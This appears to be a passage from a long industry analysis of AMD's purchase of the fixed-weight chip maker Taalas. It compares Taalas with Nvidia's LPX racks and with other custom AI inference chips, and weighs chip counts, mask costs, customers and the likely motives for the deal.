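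The test also measured speed for one user, so it can't confirm the claim about throughput per megawatt. In August, Shan and colleagues wrote that Nvidia had promised Vera Rubin results for their open benchmark, InferenceX, but hadn't delivered them. Nvidia has since publicized other benchmark results for Vera Rubin NVL72, including one from November in its *Groq 3 LPX* series. The headline result there is for the GPU rack. A test of the same GPUs with and without LPX, at several speeds and with measured power, would be much more useful to AMD's potential customers than another speed record.

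### SRAM and ROM for a trillion weights

Storing a large model in the LPUs' rewritable memory takes many chips. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 GB at 4 bits per weight. Each LPU holds 0.5 GB, so the model needs 1,000 LPUs, or 3.9 racks. Taalas plans to fit 20 billion weights on each HC2, so the same model would need 50 HC2 chips.

The table applies this calculation to three sizes of model. It counts only weights and rounds up to whole chips and racks.

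| Model | Size at 4 bits | LPUs | LPX racks | Planned HC2 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 billion weights, like Gemma 4 31B | 15.5 GB | 31 | 1, about one eighth full | 2 |
| 1 trillion weights | 500 GB | 1,000 | 4 | 50 |
| 2 trillion weights, as in Nvidia's 35-fold claim | 1,000 GB | 2,000 | 8 | 100 |

HC2's capacity is a planned figure, and Taalas hasn't shown a working HC2. If HC2 held only 8 billion weights, as HC1 does, a trillion-weight model would need 125 chips, still an eighth of the number of LPUs. Nvidia gives the LPU's computing power for 8-bit numbers, and if the LPU also has to store weights at 8 bits, the model would need twice as many LPUs as the table shows.

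Neither count includes memory for KV caches. This is a small problem with AFD because the GPUs hold the caches and could also keep the attention weights. If LPUs or Taalas chips had to generate answers without GPUs, they would need more memory than the table shows.

#### Fewer chips may not mean lower costs

Neither company has published a price for these chips, and they may differ in size, manufacturing process and power use. Fixed-model chips also have the added cost of custom masks, whereas the LPU uses the same masks whatever model it runs. Fifty different HC2 chips would need 100 custom masks, which could cost up to $30 million by the earlier estimate.

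That matters most for an operator that needs only one copy of a model. It would save 950 chips but might have to pay $30 million for masks, or more than $30,000 for every LPU it avoids buying. An operator with 100 copies would save 95,000 chips, and the masks would add only about $300 per chip saved. AMD could spread the cost of the masks over several customers if they all wanted the same open model.

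The smaller number of HC2 chips also leaves some room to replace them. An operator that changed models every six months, buying 50 new HC2 chips each time, would take almost ten years to buy as many chips as the 1,000 LPUs. But each new model would need new masks, so frequent replacement makes sense only for models that many customers use at once.

### What Nvidia gains from rewritable memory

When a developer releases new weights for a model that LPX already supports, the operator can load them. Each tray has eight LPUs with 4 GB of SRAM in total, and StorageReview describes a 400-gigabit Ethernet connection on the front. At full speed, that connection could fill the SRAM in less than a tenth of a second. Reading the weights from storage and checking the new version would take longer, but still much less than the two months Taalas says it needs.

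An update can fix a dangerous error, improve the answers or replace the model. The operator can go back to the old weights if the new ones perform badly. With Taalas chips, the operator would have to keep the old cards or run the old model on GPUs to do that.

An operator could also use LPUs to run feed-forward layers for one service and draft tokens for another, then reassign racks between the two tasks when demand changes. A Taalas chip has fewer other uses because it is made for a particular model.

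Nebius says developers will be able to use LPX through their existing programming interface, without moving to new software. This advantage comes mostly from the cloud service, and a service with Taalas chips could offer the same interface. Nvidia's more important software advantage is that Dynamo already coordinates GPUs and LPUs, while AMD hasn't announced comparable support for Taalas chips.

LPX still can't run every new model on the day of its release. The compiler schedules the work in advance, so engineers may need to adapt the compiler when a model has a new structure. Shan and colleagues note that good compilers for chips of this kind are notoriously hard to build. AFD should make it easier to support new models, since a new type of attention would run on the GPUs. AMD could benefit from the same split, but would still need new Taalas chips for a new model's feed-forward weights.

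#### The cost of guessing demand wrong

Buying LPX also carries the risk that the chips will sit idle if too few customers pay for fast answers, though the risk is smaller than with Taalas chips. Shan and colleagues argue that an operator with only GPUs can move them between fast and ordinary services from hour to hour, while one with dedicated fast chips fixes the balance when it orders them. Changing that balance later can take months of moving racks and cables.

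Some companies avoid this problem by getting more speed from their GPUs. Xiaomi and the Chinese AI company Z.ai use TileRT, the software that runs the whole decode loop as a single GPU program, in commercial services. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, TileRT reached 340 tokens per second for one user on eight B200 GPUs. It can serve only one request at a time on those GPUs, which is expensive, but the operator can return them to ordinary work when demand for fast answers falls.

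A buyer of Taalas chips has to predict both how many people will want fast answers and which model they will want them from. If the buyer is wrong about the model, the chips can end up idle even if the buyer is right about the number of people.

### How far Nvidia's example helps AMD

Nvidia has put GPUs and a very different kind of chip into one product line, written software to coordinate them and started volume production. This makes a combined system look technically feasible, and AMD doesn't need to invent the basic arrangement. AMD could also keep the chips in separate racks, as Nvidia does. It would then not need a new GPU package and could replace outdated Taalas chips without changing the GPUs.

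Nvidia's schedule is a less useful precedent. Nvidia took about eight months to go from the licence agreement to full production. At that pace, AMD would have a product in April 2027, counting from its August agreement to buy Taalas, or in July, counting from the completed purchase. But Nvidia started with a chip design that had been in commercial use for several years. AMD has HC1, which connects through PCI Express, and HC2, which nobody outside the company has seen. Separate cards that answer whole requests might be ready by then, but a system that splits every layer would probably take longer.

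By that time, AMD would also be competing with LP40, the LPU's successor, which Wccftech expects Nvidia to start shipping in racks in 2027. If LP40 has much more SRAM, a large model will need fewer chips, and Taalas's density advantage will shrink.

AMD may have more to gain from a fast companion chip than Nvidia does. Shan and colleagues report that in tests of the large model GLM-5.1, the decode phase took 18.2 seconds on AMD's MI355X, compared with 6.5 seconds on the best Nvidia system with conventional software and 3.0 seconds with TileRT. The MI355X is older than the GPUs in Helios, and AMD has promised to submit results for the newer MI455X. Better software could also close some of the gap, at less cost than a new kind of chip.

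Nvidia has given AMD no evidence about whether customers will buy chips with fixed weights. Strong LPX sales would show only that customers will pay for speed when they can still change the model. The closest test for AMD would be a customer that could buy an LPX rack but orders Taalas chips for a model it expects to keep for a year or more.

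## How AMD's plan compares with other custom inference chips

Google reportedly considered building the weights of its Gemini model into a chip but decided against it, because the chip would have gone out of date with that version of Gemini. The other large companies that design inference chips also appear to have kept the weights rewritable. So AMD has bought a technology that its main rivals have avoided. AMD also has to find buyers for such a chip, whereas Google could have used one in its own services.

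### From GPUs to fixed models

AI chips differ in how much of a model is part of the circuit:

| Kind of chip | Examples | What an operator can load |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | AMD Instinct, Nvidia Rubin | Almost any model, for training or inference |
| Programmable AI chip | Google TPU 8i, Amazon Trainium, OpenAI Jalapeño, Cerebras, Nvidia LPU | Any model the chip's software supports |
| Chip for one model type | Etched Sohu, Google Frozen v2 (planned) | New weights for models of that type |
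| Chip for one model | Taalas HC1 | Prompts and small adapters |

A designer who fixes more of the model in hardware can leave out circuits that serve only to keep the chip flexible. Taalas calls the overhead of those circuits the "programmability tax", according to AI Central.

The categories overlap somewhat. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026), Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed with the chip company Broadcom, does only inference, while Nvidia's Rubin GPUs can also train models. But OpenAI (2026) says Jalapeño is built for "current and future LLMs across the industry", so it isn't limited to OpenAI's own models.

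### Where the alternatives stand

The table covers six of these chips. The facts in the last column describe different things and come from different tests, so readers can't use them to rank the chips.

| Chip | Status | Users | One technical fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8i | Announced in April 2026, with operation planned for later in the year | Google and its cloud customers | 288 GB of HBM at 8.6 TB/s |
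| OpenAI Jalapeño | Samples under test in June 2026, with deployment planned from the end of the year | OpenAI | Over 700 tokens per second for one user of DeepSeek R1 |
| Cerebras | In commercial use | Customers of its cloud service | 44 GB of SRAM on one wafer |
| SambaNova | In commercial use | Customers of its cloud service | 916 tokens per second for one user of Llama 3.1 8B |
| Google Frozen v2 | In development, for 2028 at the earliest | Google | Projected to produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens per watt as the newest TPU |
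| Taalas HC1 | Public demonstration | No customer named | About 17,000 tokens per second for one user of Llama 3.1 8B |

In 2026 Google split a generation of its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), into separate training and inference chips for the first time. According to ServeTheHome (2026), Google explained at the Hot Chips conference that adding arithmetic units isn't enough for mixture-of-experts models because they need much more communication between chips. The inference chip, TPU 8i, has 384 MB of SRAM, which Google sized for the KV caches of reasoning models, according to *Our eighth generation TPUs*.

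Google Cloud writes that the TPU 8i's 384 MB of on-chip memory lets it hold "massive KV Caches entirely on silicon". But for Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits, 384 MB would hold only about 2,900 tokens of context, so Google must be relying on compressed caches, many chips working together, or both. The weights stay in HBM, whose bandwidth of 8.6 TB/s limits one TPU 8i to about 535 tokens per second for a single user of Llama 3.1 8B, a thirtieth of HC1's speed. Unlike HC1, however, the TPU 8i can load different models, and Google says it delivers 80% more inference performance per dollar than the previous generation.

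Google may also want a companion chip for its TPUs. In April 2026 it was in talks with the chip designer Marvell about a "memory processing unit" that would work alongside them, according to Business Recorder's *Google in talks with Marvell to build new AI chips* (2026). The companies hoped to finish the design as early as 2027.

OpenAI has said, based on early tests, that Jalapeño's performance per watt is substantially better than that of current chips. Engineering samples were running machine-learning workloads in June, according to w.media's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil inference chip for gigawatt-scale data centers* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI, Broadcom roll out Jalapeno AI chip for LLM inference* reports that OpenAI planned to start deploying the chip by the end of 2026.

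Amazon's and Microsoft's chips also use HBM. Trainium3, which Amazon released in December 2025, has 144 GB, and Maia 200, which Microsoft introduced in January 2026, has 216 GB. Meta also designs its own chips but buys GPUs from AMD and Nvidia as well. In October 2025, RTÉ cited media reports that Microsoft's and Meta's chips had run into delays or failed to match the performance of Nvidia's.

Among the start-ups, Etched is the closest to Taalas. It announced Sohu in 2024 as a chip that runs only transformers, which include nearly all large language models. An operator could load new weights but couldn't switch to a different kind of model. D-Matrix's Corsair card, introduced the same year, does arithmetic inside SRAM, so the weights are close to the circuits that use them and can still change.

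Few start-ups of this kind remain independent. Nvidia made a deal with Groq, and AI Central notes that Intel had shown interest in buying SambaNova by March 2026 and that the Japanese investor SoftBank had bought Graphcore for $600 million. AMD's purchase of Taalas continued that trend. Independent makers have trouble matching the big GPU companies' software, supply contracts and customer relationships, and Taalas now has access to AMD's.

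### Google's decision against fixed weights

In the summer of 2026, The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* described Google's project, citing two people with direct knowledge of it. Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind, came up with the original Frozen design, which built Gemini's weights into the circuit. Google set that design aside because a chip tied to a single version of Gemini would have too short a life, according to a summary in Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly developing 'Frozen v2' chip with Gemini's architecture*.

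Frozen v2 instead fixes part of Gemini's architecture but not its weights, so Google could load each new Gemini model onto the chip as long as the architecture stays the same. Google hasn't decided how much of the architecture to fix, and it sees the chip partly as a trial run for more specialized hardware. It hasn't confirmed the project, and a spokesperson said that not every project goes into production.

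This is the best evidence so far against AMD selling chips with fixed weights. Google should be close to an ideal customer for such chips, because it owns the model, knows when the next version is coming and has enough traffic to keep a very large number of chips busy. It also wouldn't have to trust another chip designer with its weights. If Google can get 6 to 10 times as many tokens per watt without fixing the weights, the extra gain from fixing them may not be worth the risk.

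This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because Google competes on the quality of its best model and replaces it often, which a company with a narrow task has less reason to do. It is also unclear how long Google expected each new chip to take. If it planned a complete redesign for every version of Gemini, Taalas's method of changing only two layers would remove much of the delay, though Google would still replace each version as often.

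### Building for yourself and selling to others

A cloud company that designs its own chip can decide which of its services will use it, see how much traffic a model gets, and have its own engineers adapt the software. AMD has to persuade customers to forecast a model's traffic and adapt their software. But AMD can spread the cost of the masks over several customers, which a cloud company building only for itself can't do.

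Google leases TPUs to Meta, offers them to cloud customers and hopes to win sales equal to 10% of Nvidia's annual revenue, according to The Decoder's *Google's "Frozen v2" chip reportedly bakes Gemini's architecture directly into silicon*. But The Decoder doesn't expect Google to sell Frozen v2 to outsiders, because the chip is useful only while Gemini keeps the same architecture. A Taalas chip for a closed model would have the same problem, which is one reason open models look like the more natural market for AMD.

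#### AMD's sales beside Nvidia's

AMD's data-centre business brought in $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 97% more than a year earlier, out of total revenue of $13.4 billion (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). The business made an operating profit of about $2.9 billion, or 34% of its sales. These figures include EPYC processors as well as Instinct GPUs, so AMD's AI chip sales alone are lower. Demand for EPYC is also rising because AI agents do part of their work on ordinary processors (Wheatley, 2026, *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*).

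Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in its own third quarter, which ended about a month later, almost nine times AMD's total. At Nvidia's current rate of sales, even Google's 10% target would be worth about $46 billion a year, more than the roughly $34 billion a year that AMD's entire data-centre business now brings in. AMD therefore has to compete with Google as well as Nvidia for outside customers.

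AMD has also offered some of its largest customers financial incentives. It gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 10% of the company if OpenAI deploys enough AMD hardware, and it has committed to investing $5 billion in Anthropic. Wheatley reports that AMD also put $1 billion into Meta's latest share sale. A customer for fixed-model chips might ask for a different incentive, such as a discount on new cards if the model goes out of use early.

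### Who could use a fixed-model chip

No company appears to have announced that it will buy a Taalas chip, before or after AMD's purchase. The possible customers fall into three groups.

Companies such as Cerebras and Groq sell access to popular open-weight models, including Llama 3.1 8B. They know how many tokens each model generates, and a fixed-model chip could lower their costs or let them charge more for speed. But they attract developers partly by offering new models soon after release. They could afford to put only their most heavily used models on fixed chips, and would still need other hardware for the rest. Cerebras and Groq also sell their own chips, so cloud companies that rent GPUs are more likely buyers.

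OpenAI and Anthropic each have a model with enough traffic to justify a fixed-model chip, and both are already AMD customers. OpenAI plans to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD hardware. But OpenAI made its Jalapeño chip programmable, and Tech Brew cites an earlier report that Anthropic is working with Samsung on a chip. Both laboratories have good reasons to keep control of their hardware and to avoid chips that can't run next year's model.

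Fixed-model chips suit voice assistants because people notice any delay, according to The Next Web's *Google is building a chip with Gemini baked into the silicon*. The benefit depends on how much text the model generates before it speaks. An H200 generates an opening sentence of 50 tokens in about 0.2 seconds, fast enough for most conversations. If the model first generates 500 tokens of hidden reasoning, the wait is 2.2 seconds on the H200 and 0.03 seconds on HC1.

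Phones and other devices would need a much smaller chip, since an HC1 card draws about 200 watts. At HC1's density, a model with 1 billion weights would take up about 100 mm², roughly the size of a phone's main processor. People keep a phone for several years, so a manufacturer would have to choose a model that will still be good enough by then. AMD has announced nothing about using Taalas's technology in phones.

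So far the most enthusiastic public interest has come from individuals. Readers commenting on Tom's Hardware's article wanted a card for home computers, robots or live translation. Individual buyers would be hard to serve profitably at first, because each would buy one card and they might all want different models.

Large cloud companies might be more interested in a combined system than in Taalas's chip alone. Harold argues in *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference* that a company that hesitates to buy a chip for one model may accept it as part of an AMD system that does most of its work on programmable hardware. This is plausible because the customer would risk only part of its budget. But AMD would still have to show that the Taalas chip does enough work to justify its price.

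Meta has agreed to buy up to 6 gigawatts of GPUs that AMD customized for its workloads, in a deal that could be worth up to $100 billion over several years, according to AI Central. These GPUs can still run any model, although Meta had the money and traffic to ask for a more specialized chip.

### Lisa Su's view of the market

According to a transcript from AMD (2025), Su said in a June 2025 speech that customers need several kinds of chip because there is "really no one-size-fits-all". But she expected GPUs to be "the vast majority" of the market for AI inference, because algorithms change so fast that customers want hardware they can reprogram. Kwon reports that she still held both views in July 2026.

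AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, told a technology conference in December 2025 that custom chips would make up 20% to 25% of a $1 trillion data-centre market (AMD, 2025). AMD has since raised its forecast for AI accelerators to about $1.4 trillion a year by 2030, according to *AMD Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). If Hu's share still holds, custom chips would be worth about $280 billion to $350 billion a year. Most of that would probably go to programmable chips that large cloud companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPUs, so AMD could compete for only a small part of it with Taalas.

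Su expects operators to divide inference among more kinds of chip. At a press session in July, she said there would be more "workload disaggregation", at a pace that depends partly on cost, and that AMD can mix and match different computing technologies, according to GamesBeat's *Why AMD CEO Lisa Su is so confident about the AI boom*. Taalas's chips fit this view if they take over a limited amount of stable work alongside Instinct GPUs. AMD has given no sign of wanting to replace the GPUs with them.

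### Why AMD may have bought Taalas

Analysts and journalists have explained the purchase in several ways, and more than one of them could be right.

#### A cheap option on a new technology

The full price is about what AMD's data-centre business makes in operating profit in three months, and AMD may end up paying only about half of it. If inference keeps growing and some models stay in use for years, AMD will own a technology that would take rivals time to copy. Otherwise AMD will lose money, but not enough to threaten the company.

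Harold adds that the technology is worth more to AMD than it was to Taalas alone. As a start-up, Taalas had to pick the right model, have the chips made and find enough customers before the model went out of date. AMD can use fixed weights only where they make sense and sell GPUs for everything else.

This explanation leaves out the costs beyond the purchase price. AMD would still have to finish HC2, write software and build systems while its engineers are busy with Helios. Analysts already expect AMD to spend more. In August, they raised their forecasts of its 2026 capital expenditure by 84% and cut those of its free cash flow by 14%, according to S&P Global (2026).

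#### A response to Nvidia's Groq deal

AMD signed the Taalas agreement about eight months after Nvidia's deal with Groq, and both companies wanted chips that generate answers faster than GPUs. Kwon presents the purchase as part of AMD's pursuit of Nvidia. At the July press session, a journalist told Su that AMD seemed to be "still following Nvidia". She replied that AMD had chosen a different approach, combining smaller chips and offering the right chip for each workload.

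Nvidia's Groq deal may have made AMD's managers more willing to pay for inference technology, and the timing fits, but the deal doesn't explain why they picked Taalas. AMD already had an answer to Groq in its Cerebras partnership, which it announced two weeks before the Taalas agreement. When a journalist asked whether that partnership was a stopgap until AMD built something similar, Su said AMD didn't start anything with that idea. If AMD had only wanted to match Nvidia, buying a company with a programmable chip would have been the more obvious choice.

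#### A purchase of engineers and a design method

Futurum calls the inference product "the cover story" and thinks AMD was really buying a team that knows its architecture and a method for turning a model into a chip in two months. It expects AMD to have the engineers customize chips for large customers, as AMD did for Meta, and suggests that a customer's fixed circuits could take up one quarter of a GPU.

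The analyst Holger Mueller called AMD's earlier hiring of Untether AI's engineers an "acquihire" because AMD didn't buy the company outright, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). AMD bought Taalas outright, and even the guaranteed part of the price comes to about $60 million for each of Taalas's roughly 25 employees, which is hard to explain unless AMD also wanted the technology.

The founders' knowledge of AMD may also be less useful than Futurum thinks. Futurum itself says they have spent about a decade building other kinds of chips, and AMD's GPUs have changed a great deal in that time.

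Futurum makes a stronger case for the value of a fast design method, and Harold agrees that the method may be worth more than HC1. Futurum connects it to new Synopsys software that AMD is evaluating, in which AI agents do much of the chip design. It suggests that combining the two could bring the design time below two months. But Taalas's method doesn't shorten the work of designing a new GPU, and Futurum says the two-month figure still needs to be confirmed in production.

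#### An expensive bet on a small market

SoftBank paid $600 million for Graphcore, which had been selling AI chips for years. AMD guaranteed more than twice as much for Taalas, a company with one demonstration chip and no announced customers. Google's decision suggests that even a company with huge traffic may not want fixed weights.

To recover the guaranteed $1.5 billion, AMD would need to sell about $2.8 billion worth of Taalas cards, or 1.4 million cards. This assumes that the cards sell for $2,000 each, as assumed earlier, and earn AMD's overall gross margin of 54%. It also excludes the cost of further development. AMD would need 140 orders of 10,000 cards, which seems unlikely for small models like Llama 3.1 8B.

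A larger model, with a trillion weights, would need 50 of the planned HC2 chips, so a customer that wanted 1,000 copies would buy 50,000 chips. At the same price per chip, 28 such orders would bring in the required $2.8 billion. That is only 0.2% of the $1.4 trillion a year that AMD forecasts for 2030, so the market for fixed-model chips could be very small by AMD's standards and still pay for the purchase. The purchase price looks high if AMD can sell only chips like HC1, but much more reasonable if HC2 works and a few large customers are willing to keep the same model for a year or more.
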